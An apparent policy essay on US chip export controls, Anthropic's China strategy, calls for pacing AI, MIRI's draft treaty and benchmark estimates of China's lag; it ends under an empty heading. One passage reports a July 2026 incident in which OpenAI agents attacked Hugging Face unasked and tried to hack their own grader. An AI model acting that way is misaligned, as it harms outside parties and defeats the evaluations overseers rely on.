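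There is some evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Chan told the podcast that Beijing cares less about superintelligence than about cheap models, robots and everyday uses, partly because China's workforce is shrinking. He pointed out that the government had turned away H200s to protect its own chip industry, which a country racing to superintelligence would hardly do. But Beijing has let in far more H200s since he spoke in May 2026. A Western writer who toured Chinese AI institutes and companies told The Wire China that people there brought up AI safety unprompted. Friends in the Biden administration who had worked on the chip controls had led him to expect the opposite. His account is only one visitor's impression, and a local publisher had arranged his trip.

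But in 2017, five years before the controls, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chan himself traces Chinese anxiety about falling behind to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beating the world's best Go players and to the release of ChatGPT. The two countries would probably compete over AI whatever American officials said, but it seems they could still avoid a headlong race to superintelligence.

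Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, thinks such a race would be suicidal for both countries. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) replies to Amodei's entente proposal. It distinguishes an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. He believes AI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West scales up quickly, he expects China to do the same and both to cut corners on safety.

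Some invented numbers show how this changes the incentives. Suppose a country scores 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, 0 if its rival does so, and −10 if anyone loses control. If neither races, each scores 0.5 from safer kinds of AI. Two racers have equal chances of winning, and the risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. The average scores are then:

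| | No risk of losing control | 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.5 each | −0.55 each |
| Only one races | 1 for the racer, 0 for the other | −0.1 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Neither races | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Without the risk, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With the risk, a country does best if both hold back and worst if it alone holds back. Tegmark quotes a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", which in this example is true of the two countries together but not of each one separately. A reader commenting on his essay put it better by saying that the winning move is an agreement. Each country would also need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

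Tegmark's conclusion gets stronger if a second racer adds to the danger. If joining the race raised the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, a country would score −1.6 by joining and −1 by staying out, so it should stay out even if its rival didn't. Someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule as much as losing control of AI would score losing to China at −10 instead of 0. Mutual restraint would still be best, but holding back alone would now score −10 instead of −1, so verification would have to be far more reliable. Amodei is closer to this second view. Tegmark notes that Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI but predicts that they won't.

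Tegmark proposes that each country first set its own safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met them. They could not develop AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that they could control it, much as regulators require proof that a jet engine's chance of failing in any hour is below 0.0001 per cent. He expects both governments to do this out of self-interest, then to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. The plan is appealing because it needs little trust at the start. But a government that already believes its companies can control AGI has no selfish reason to stop them, and nobody yet knows how to calculate such a failure rate for AI.

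### The Chinese threat in American politics

People who want to slow or regulate American AI are often told that China would then win. Chan thinks this race mentality is making the United States reckless, since it implies that every safeguard is a handicap. He cited a 2025 speech in which Vice-President JD Vance warned against letting worries about safety hold back American AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the country would lose the race unless President Trump's promise to scrap ten regulations for each new one covered AI. In that case he was using the race with China to argue against a chip control, the AI Diffusion Rule.

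Critics of AI can also become targets. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* describes how the head of an advocacy group called Build American AI tries to make prominent critics look bad. The group is backed by Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The article appeared the week Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion of AI's dangers and the need for international cooperation. Robert Wright, who publishes Nonzero, argued on a Lawfare podcast that treating AI as a race with China is self-defeating.

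Hostility to China can also spare officials from explaining what a policy is for. Helen Toner, a China specialist and former OpenAI board member, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the export controls. She said people could support a measure because it would hurt China, without deciding how to tell whether it was working.

Anthropic can reply that it has not used China as an excuse to escape regulation. Amodei argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025. That September the company endorsed California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish their safety plans, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. It is also possible to favour controls without the race mentality, as Chan does. He would keep the existing controls because even a few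 months' lead gives Americans time to test their defences against AI cyberattacks, but he wants the government to step back from the all-out race.

Anthropic also expects a longer lead to weaken the use of China as an excuse not to regulate AI, because officials would be less afraid of losing ground. Recent history gives little support for this. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) compared the alarm over DeepSeek to the "missile gap", John F. Kennedy's claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles when it was behind. Mowshowitz estimated that the United States was many months ahead in AI, yet people still cited China as a reason not to regulate. They may keep doing so however long the lead becomes, and Anthropic's own warnings help make the threat sound credible.

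### Anthropic's commercial interest

Current Affairs says the arms race will be "very profitable" for Amodei's company. Tegmark is similarly suspicious of the argument for scaling quickly, noting that the tobacco and oil industries also found creative arguments against regulation when they had profits to defend. Neither point shows that Anthropic is insincere, but the company would plausibly gain from its own proposals.

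Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors. Anthropic also needs chips, and according to Zvi, Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes to Western buyers, so each chip that doesn't go to China is available to Anthropic or another customer. A law against distillation would protect Claude directly, and promoting American AI abroad would bring customers to its developers.

Amodei has said that he had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model and that his rivals for business contracts were Google and OpenAI, according to Rude Vulture. This suggests that he has little to gain today from hurting Chinese firms. His remarks are less informative about the future, because the controls may be one reason Chinese models are weaker. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also warns that cheap, good-enough Chinese models could win much of the world market.

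Anthropic's position has also cost it revenue. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic has also campaigned against chip sales by Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months after that agreement, Amodei publicly condemned Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

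Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in opposing stricter controls, so motives alone can't settle the dispute. Anthropic's commercial interest matters most where the company is the only source of the evidence. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, and several groups have tested DeepSeek's safeguards. But Anthropic's claims about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train and how many fraudulent accounts Chinese developers have opened deserve more caution, because outsiders can't easily check them.

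### Coordination advocates who support chip controls

When Tegmark quotes Amodei's proposal, he treats the phrase "scaling quickly" as crucial. His suicide race argument is against building AGI, and it applies equally if China has no American chips, so someone can accept all of it and still want to restrict chip exports to China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts AI development. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model and ban research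 that brings superintelligence closer. The drafters assume that the members won't trust one another, so the treaty relies on tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

Members would gather their chips into a small number of declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor them. An unmonitored site could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which MIRI prices at about $500,000 in 2025. This limit is roughly a fiftieth of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on rented chips starts to require a licence. The plan is conceivable because only a few firms can make advanced chips, and a coalition that includes them can count new chips as they leave the factory.

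The treaty also needs export controls. As MIRI's governance team explains in a post defending the draft, a halt by the leading country alone would fail because the second-place country would catch up and carry on, and a halt by both could fail if a third country kept going. Members would therefore refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, and would stop them from using members' chips remotely. The outsiders' existing chips would lose value as they wore out or became obsolete. Members would get access to monitored compute for beneficial uses. A country that kept trying to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on its project, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

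These measures resemble what Anthropic wants, but in MIRI's plan China is a founding member and helps enforce the controls, while Anthropic wants to use them against China. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a submission to BIS, discusses how American export rules would interact with a coordinated pause on dangerous AI. However, supporting a system that can track chips doesn't commit anyone to denying them to China before there is a treaty.

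Export controls might even make the treaty harder to enforce. Chan believes that they slow Chinese AI in the short run but speed up China's effort to make its own chips. If China no longer needed foreign machines, it could leave the agreement and keep training AI. MIRI's plan would give a departing member twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, but it would be hard to force a country with its own complete supply chain to comply. MIRI warns that a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

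Mowshowitz makes a different argument for controls. He thinks highly capable AI could end human control of the future, and he disagrees with people who put beating China ahead of preventing that. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, however, he argues from their premise. If America must reach superintelligence first, what matters is who has the chips to build it, not Nvidia's share of the chip market. Selling chips to China, or to countries likely to pass them on, gives up America's advantage. China already has more electricity, so with enough chips it might overtake America. Anyone who says America must win should therefore want stricter controls. Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares.

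The argument is good against Sacks, who wanted America to win and opposed the Diffusion Rule, but it gives no reason for controls to someone who doesn't want a race at all. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that trying to win was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who lies under a jammed guillotine and points out how to fix it. Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Mowshowitz believes controls also follow from his own view that nobody should build superintelligence soon. That answers the charge of inconsistency but not Ngo's worry about the effect, because officials who accept the argument may both tighten the controls and become keener to race.

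A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, would rather let the United States keep harming its own AI industry. He thinks Chinese developers have little interest in AGI and would use any chips they gained less dangerously. He accepts that keeping chips in Western hands could make a later ban easier to enforce or negotiate, but he would give that up for a few more years before anyone builds AGI.

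## How Anthropic combines chip controls with calls for cooperation

Anthropic says it wants both chip controls and cooperation with China, and has explained the combination in several ways. In October 2024 Amodei hoped that autocracies would eventually stop competing in return for AI's benefits. In early 2025 he said a lead would give American developers spare time that they could use for safety, and in May 2026 the company argued that a lead would help Washington bargain. By September 2026 Amodei wanted China to join a deliberate slowdown. Each time, he or the company also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

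### The entente

Amodei first set out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about what powerful AI could do for medicine, the economy and poor countries. He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he proposed an "entente strategy":

1. A coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. This gives it a clear advantage, perhaps only for a while.
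2. The coalition uses AI to become militarily superior.
3. It offers AI's benefits to more and more countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
4. The remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same bargain, which means giving up the competition and receiving the benefits.

Dario Amodei called military strength the stick and the benefits of AI the carrot. He thought that if all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy had no serious rival.

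In this plan, cooperation with autocracies comes last, after the democracies have won. Under the bargain, a country like China would have to accept military inferiority permanently, and Amodei did not explain why its leaders would prefer that to racing harder. The plan also does not include slowing AI development. Tegmark attacked it because the democracies would start by building quickly.

Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The programme led to the international agency that now inspects nuclear plants, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. A government that shares a technology with both civilian and military uses needs some way to keep the civilian uses separate from the military ones.

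### Amodei's answer on ChinaTalk

In his February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that export controls and his warnings about racing weren't really opposed. He admitted that wanting America to stay ahead was "in tension" with wanting to develop AI carefully, but explained how he thought controls eased that tension.

He called it "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if Americans simply slowed themselves down. A country can stay ahead by moving faster, but holding its rival back leaves it more time to be careful. In his example, if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. He added that the approach "may be futile".

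The example explains why controls appeal to someone who fears both AI and the Chinese government. It depends on how many months the controls add to the American lead, and on whether American developers use some of that time for safety work. Amodei could not imagine a lead of more than about two years.

Schneider also asked how American companies could encourage one another to be safe, and whether the same could work with China. Amodei replied that one law can bind all the American companies, so each knows that its rivals must take the same precautions. He saw no law that could bind the United States and China in the same way, and described their relations as a "Hobbesian international anarchy". He had heard that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China found little interest. He expected treaties or shared goals to make AI perhaps 10 per cent safer, and thought governments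 should "absolutely seize that 10%".

However, he said a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilisation might change his mind, because it might persuade both governments to pause or slow down. He did not think one existed, and told people who wanted a pause that producing one was their "number one task". He also hoped that Chinese developers would copy Anthropic's safety methods, and thought that cooperation would probably come through contacts between researchers.

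Amodei proposed selling access to AI models as a way to share a dual-use technology. An American company could run a model in its own data centres and let Chinese customers use it over the internet to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or finding submarines. This is safer than handing over the model, because the company can monitor requests and cut customers off. But the filter would have to detect military research that looks like ordinary engineering, and Chinese customers would depend on a foreign company that could stop serving them at any time.

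In the longer run, Amodei wanted "some kind of international governance of the technology", and he hoped the United States would lead in setting it up. He said the plan could not simply be to crush America's adversaries, and he doubted this would even work. He described a stable arrangement that both powers could live with, which leaves more room for China than the entente does, although the United States would still negotiate it from a position of strength.

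### A buffer to spend on safety

Amodei turned the example of the six months into a general argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and the autocracies would keep going if the democracies stopped. He did not see how anyone could convince the autocracies to stop when so much money and military power was at stake and there was no means of enforcement.

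Amodei thought AI development could be slowed slightly. If democracies denied autocracies chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, he argued, the democracies would gain a "buffer" that let them build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably first. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among companies inside the democracies.

The buffer exists even if China refuses to talk, so this argument appeals to anyone who thinks negotiations will probably fail. But because the argument does not depend on China's cooperation, the January essay gives no strong reason to negotiate.

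Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was a "decent chance" that much more significant government action would eventually be warranted. He said this would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January, and an understanding of the danger specific enough to write rules against it. He had described a similar condition on ChinaTalk a year earlier.

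### Bargaining from strength

By May Anthropic had added another argument for a US lead, writing in its *2028* paper that the prospects for productive engagement with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It seems to have two reasons. The country with the best models can do more to shape how others build theirs, and Anthropic expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade as well as AI governance. The paper calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states.

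The American lead over China provides both a buffer for safety work and leverage in negotiations, and these two uses can conflict. Each month that American developers spend on safety tests shortens the lead by a month, which reduces the leverage. In Amodei's example, they would start with a 24-month lead and keep 18 months of it, which might be enough for both purposes. With a lead of only a few months, they would have to choose between the two.

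Anthropic's proposals for engagement were modest. It supported dialogue with Chinese AI experts "when possible" and efforts to identify shared challenges, but it did not propose a treaty. It also disliked the word "race" because, in its view, the competition has no finish line at which one country wins for good. Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" assumes that there is one. If Anthropic is right, the two governments would have to keep bargaining for years, and a lead would have to last that long to be useful throughout.

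Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and this would be an obvious subject for talks. On ChinaTalk Amodei had called open release mostly a "red herring", because what mattered was how powerful a model was. The *2028* paper takes the danger more seriously, noting that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and then use it for cyberattacks or to help make weapons of mass destruction. Neither government can recall such a model once it is out, so American caution would offer little protection against a dangerous Chinese release.

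In another essay, published in June, Amodei sought cooperation mainly among democratic countries. He wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data collection on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. He had become convinced that AI was now a tool of national strategic importance because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted democratic countries to keep leading in AI and to coordinate with one another. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as an alliance of like-minded countries using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

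Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepted Amodei's account of the danger but objected to his remedy. It argued that if the risks are as large as he says, governance must extend beyond one alliance. It proposed a United Nations process on how to verify limits on frontier AI, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that distrusted each other. It also proposed a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would address risks that cross borders, but the United States and China would both have to give an outside body power over their most valuable technology. Amodei's alliance is easier to form because it leaves out China, whose agreement is the hardest to get.

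### The turn to pacing

That summer, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They cited the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and called for the ability to control the pace of development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little, because a company can support having this ability without promising to slow down.

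On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He meant that companies would keep training models and making progress, but slowly enough that they had time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators had time to confirm that they had done so.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If this went unchecked, the systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program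 grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He said milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models misbehave in informative ways, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

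This is a reasonable case for delaying the research, but the time had other uses too. Governments could have used the years after 2023 to negotiate, and engineers could have developed ways to track chips and check what data centres are doing. Much of that work did not depend on how capable the models were. Verification is now one of the main obstacles Amodei mentions.

His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

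- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law.
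- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. It did not promise to slow down alone.

The step about authoritarian governments is mostly about China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In January he had seen no way to persuade autocracies to stop, but in September he was asking democratic governments to try to slow AI jointly with autocracies. His requests on chips were no less strict. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful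 AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also asked for action against distillation and for better security at AI companies.

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", and notes that this echoes the Biden administration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, used nearly the same words about advanced chips in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls. Beijing had heard the phrase before as an explanation of American export policy, and it rejected the essay within two days.

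### How a slowdown depends on the lead

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by the democracies without China should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If those companies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei had earlier imagined, on ChinaTalk, giving up a quarter of the lead, whereas the new limit would in principle allow American developers to give up all of it.

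Simple arithmetic shows why he wants both chip controls and Chinese cooperation. Let L be the American lead in months. Let *a* be the speed of American progress after the slowdown and *c* the speed of Chinese progress, each as a fraction of the present American speed. If *c* stays larger than *a*, China catches up after L ÷ (*c* − *a*) months.

Suppose the American lead is six months, American developers halve their speed, and Chinese developers continue at the Americans' original speed. China catches up after 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months. The Americans make six months' worth of progress in that year, so the slowdown gives them six extra months to work on safety. Slowing more sharply would use up the lead sooner but still give them only six extra months.

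If chip controls hold Chinese developers to three-quarters of that speed, China catches up after 24 months, and the Americans gain 12 extra months. If China instead agrees to halve its speed too, it never catches up, and both countries can go slowly for as long as the agreement holds.

Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Yet in May Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months", and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. On these assumptions, American companies could not gain a full year by slowing down alone. They would need a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement. Chip controls and an agreement both reduce *c*, but the controls do so without China's consent. Coordination advocates who oppose the controls think they make an agreement less likely, an effect the formula does not include.

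It also treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, although Anthropic's own account links the two. If Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models, slower American progress will slow them too. The lead would then last longer than the arithmetic suggests, and American companies could safely slow down somewhat more.

If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could appear within 6 to 12 months, new chip export controls will have little time to work, because Chinese developers can keep using the chips they already have. In that period, American developers would have to rely mostly on their existing lead and on whatever China agreed to.

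A policy of slowing down "by the lead" would also require someone to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities it concerns, how large it is and how long it will last. The United States could have the better model for mathematics while China used more AI in its factories. Developers also do not release some of their best models, so Americans could underestimate Chinese progress. A company that did not want to slow down could always claim that the lead was too short.

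Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, sees a deeper contradiction. He says Amodei warns that AI in general may escape human control, but assumes that AI in China will obey the Chinese government. The passage Bauschard quotes does not quite support this, because Amodei worries about both possibilities in it. He writes that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

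The words "carefully preventing" are harder to defend. Shultz, a journalist critical of Anthropic, calls them patently untrue and points to the misbehaviour OpenAI had just disclosed in its models. Amodei's essay supports him, since much of its case for slowing down rests on an American company losing control of its agents. Shultz also thinks Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Anthropic had said in May that growing numbers of researchers in China's AI companies and policy community were concerned, but that the companies' practices lagged behind American ones.

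### What Anthropic would offer in return

The incentive for China to cooperate has become less concrete since 2024. On ChinaTalk, Amodei proposed selling Chinese customers access to American models, but Anthropic already refused to serve users in China. It later banned majority Chinese-owned firms too, going further than any other frontier company, as Chhabra told the Senate. Anthropic may intend to share the benefits once China has agreed to limits, but for now Beijing would have to trust that it will.

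Neither the interview nor the *2028* paper proposes relaxing the chip controls in exchange for an agreement. Accounts of the September essay likewise describe a call to keep and strengthen them. But the controls can work as leverage only if slowing down would get China better treatment.

Offering China chips in return for a promise to slow down is risky, because the chips would also help it speed up if it broke that promise. The trade would be much safer if inspectors could monitor the chips, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. Amodei's embedded evaluators might help too, but Beijing would have to let them into Chinese companies, and it would surely want equal access to American ones. Anthropic may also think that a negotiator should not announce concessions in advance.

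On ChinaTalk, Amodei said that his concern was with authoritarian government, and that his view would be "completely different" if China had liberalised. If China must liberalise before the controls are lifted, no promise about AI would be enough. If China must instead build AI safely and not use it to dominate others, inspectors could in principle check at least part of that. Advocates of coordination would have much less reason to object to this second condition.

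For now Amodei seems most confident of a narrow agreement. Shultz reports that in a CBS interview after the September essay, Amodei said he had a "hawkish position on China" but thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. Such a treaty is easier than an agreement to slow down because neither government gives up an advantage by denying help to terrorists. Slowing down would require both to give something up, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

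Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, writes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that the September essay also mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He accepts that Amodei's arguments for the controls may be sound, but he would put less emphasis on them and on the contest between democracy and autocracy, and start with what both countries stand to lose. That would change the proposal's tone, but China would still want to know whether the controls could ever end.

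## Whether chip controls keep the United States ahead

In tests published during 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. That is a short lead given that the United States has more than ten times as much AI computing power. The chip controls probably explain part of the lead, but Chinese developers also have much less money. They narrow the gap by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and learning from American models.

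### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures the American lead on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago the best American model last scored within a point of it. From 2023 to late 2025 the lead averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14 months, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

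For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. This also serves as a comparison of China and the United States, because the highest-scoring open models of the period were all Chinese. Between January and late May, open models were four months behind on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the seven-month estimate of the American lead, because this test was more lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. An earlier Epoch analysis had put open models three months behind, so the gap may have grown slightly.

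If an open model must actually have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The gap in scores suggests a similar lag. Open models were eight points behind, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which puts them about seven months behind.

Some of this variation is unavoidable, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the scores move in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle these jumps. Counting from the American model that scored just below the Chinese model exaggerates the gap, while counting from the one just above understates it. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines through both countries' results and compare the lines.

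The choice of tests can matter more than the method. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI used the models' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. By this measure, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, close to the best American models. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

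Public tests can hide a gap because developers tune their models to them, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do this more. The tests also stop distinguishing between models once every model gets nearly everything right. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, the real gap may be almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The post adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' performance. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro itself, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. CAISI is a US government office and might welcome a result that makes China look bad, but it says it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

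Press reports sometimes give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound almost closed. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. These percentages are differences in performance scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied on one of CAISI's mathematics contests, though GPT-5.5 was clearly the better model overall.

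For China, being months behind matters less for some purposes than for others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A customer who wants cheap code may not care that a better model exists. But the security argument for controls is about the most dangerous abilities, where a lead of a few months can give defenders time to prepare.

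Hacking is the best-measured of those abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

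AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so Chinese models had been catching up on hacking. But in April 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not claim that open models would soon repeat them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, trailed the best American models in cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the leading American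 models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about half the flaws. The institutes called their results preliminary and did not use them to estimate a lag in months.

Later figures suggest that the American lead stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October result that puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the general lag might reach nine months, and gave scores of 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ahmed attributes the lag partly to the curbs on renting chips and better defences against distillation. But the November rule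 on rented chips had been in force for only eight days, so it can hardly have affected a model that was already finished.

All these tests cover only models that outsiders can use. American companies hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons, as Epoch AI notes, so the true lead could be longer than the measured one.

### The gap in computing power

Anthropic takes both of its figures for the compute gap from other people's analyses. One analysis compares Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps and puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The other estimates an 11-to-1 American advantage under tighter controls.

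The comparison with Huawei covers only the chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in a year. It leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, those of China's smaller chipmakers, and the many American chips that Chinese companies already own or rent. It also counts only arithmetic operations, although a chip's memory and its connections to other chips affect how useful it is. A falling share also doesn't mean falling production, since Huawei's share would halve if Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed the same.

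The ratio of 11 is more useful because it concerns the compute that each country can use, but it is uncertain. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says the United States already has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Tighter controls should raise the ratio, so the two estimates presumably count different things. One likely difference is how they treat chips in Malaysia or Singapore that an American firm makes, a local firm owns and a Chinese firm rents.

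### How many months the gap is worth

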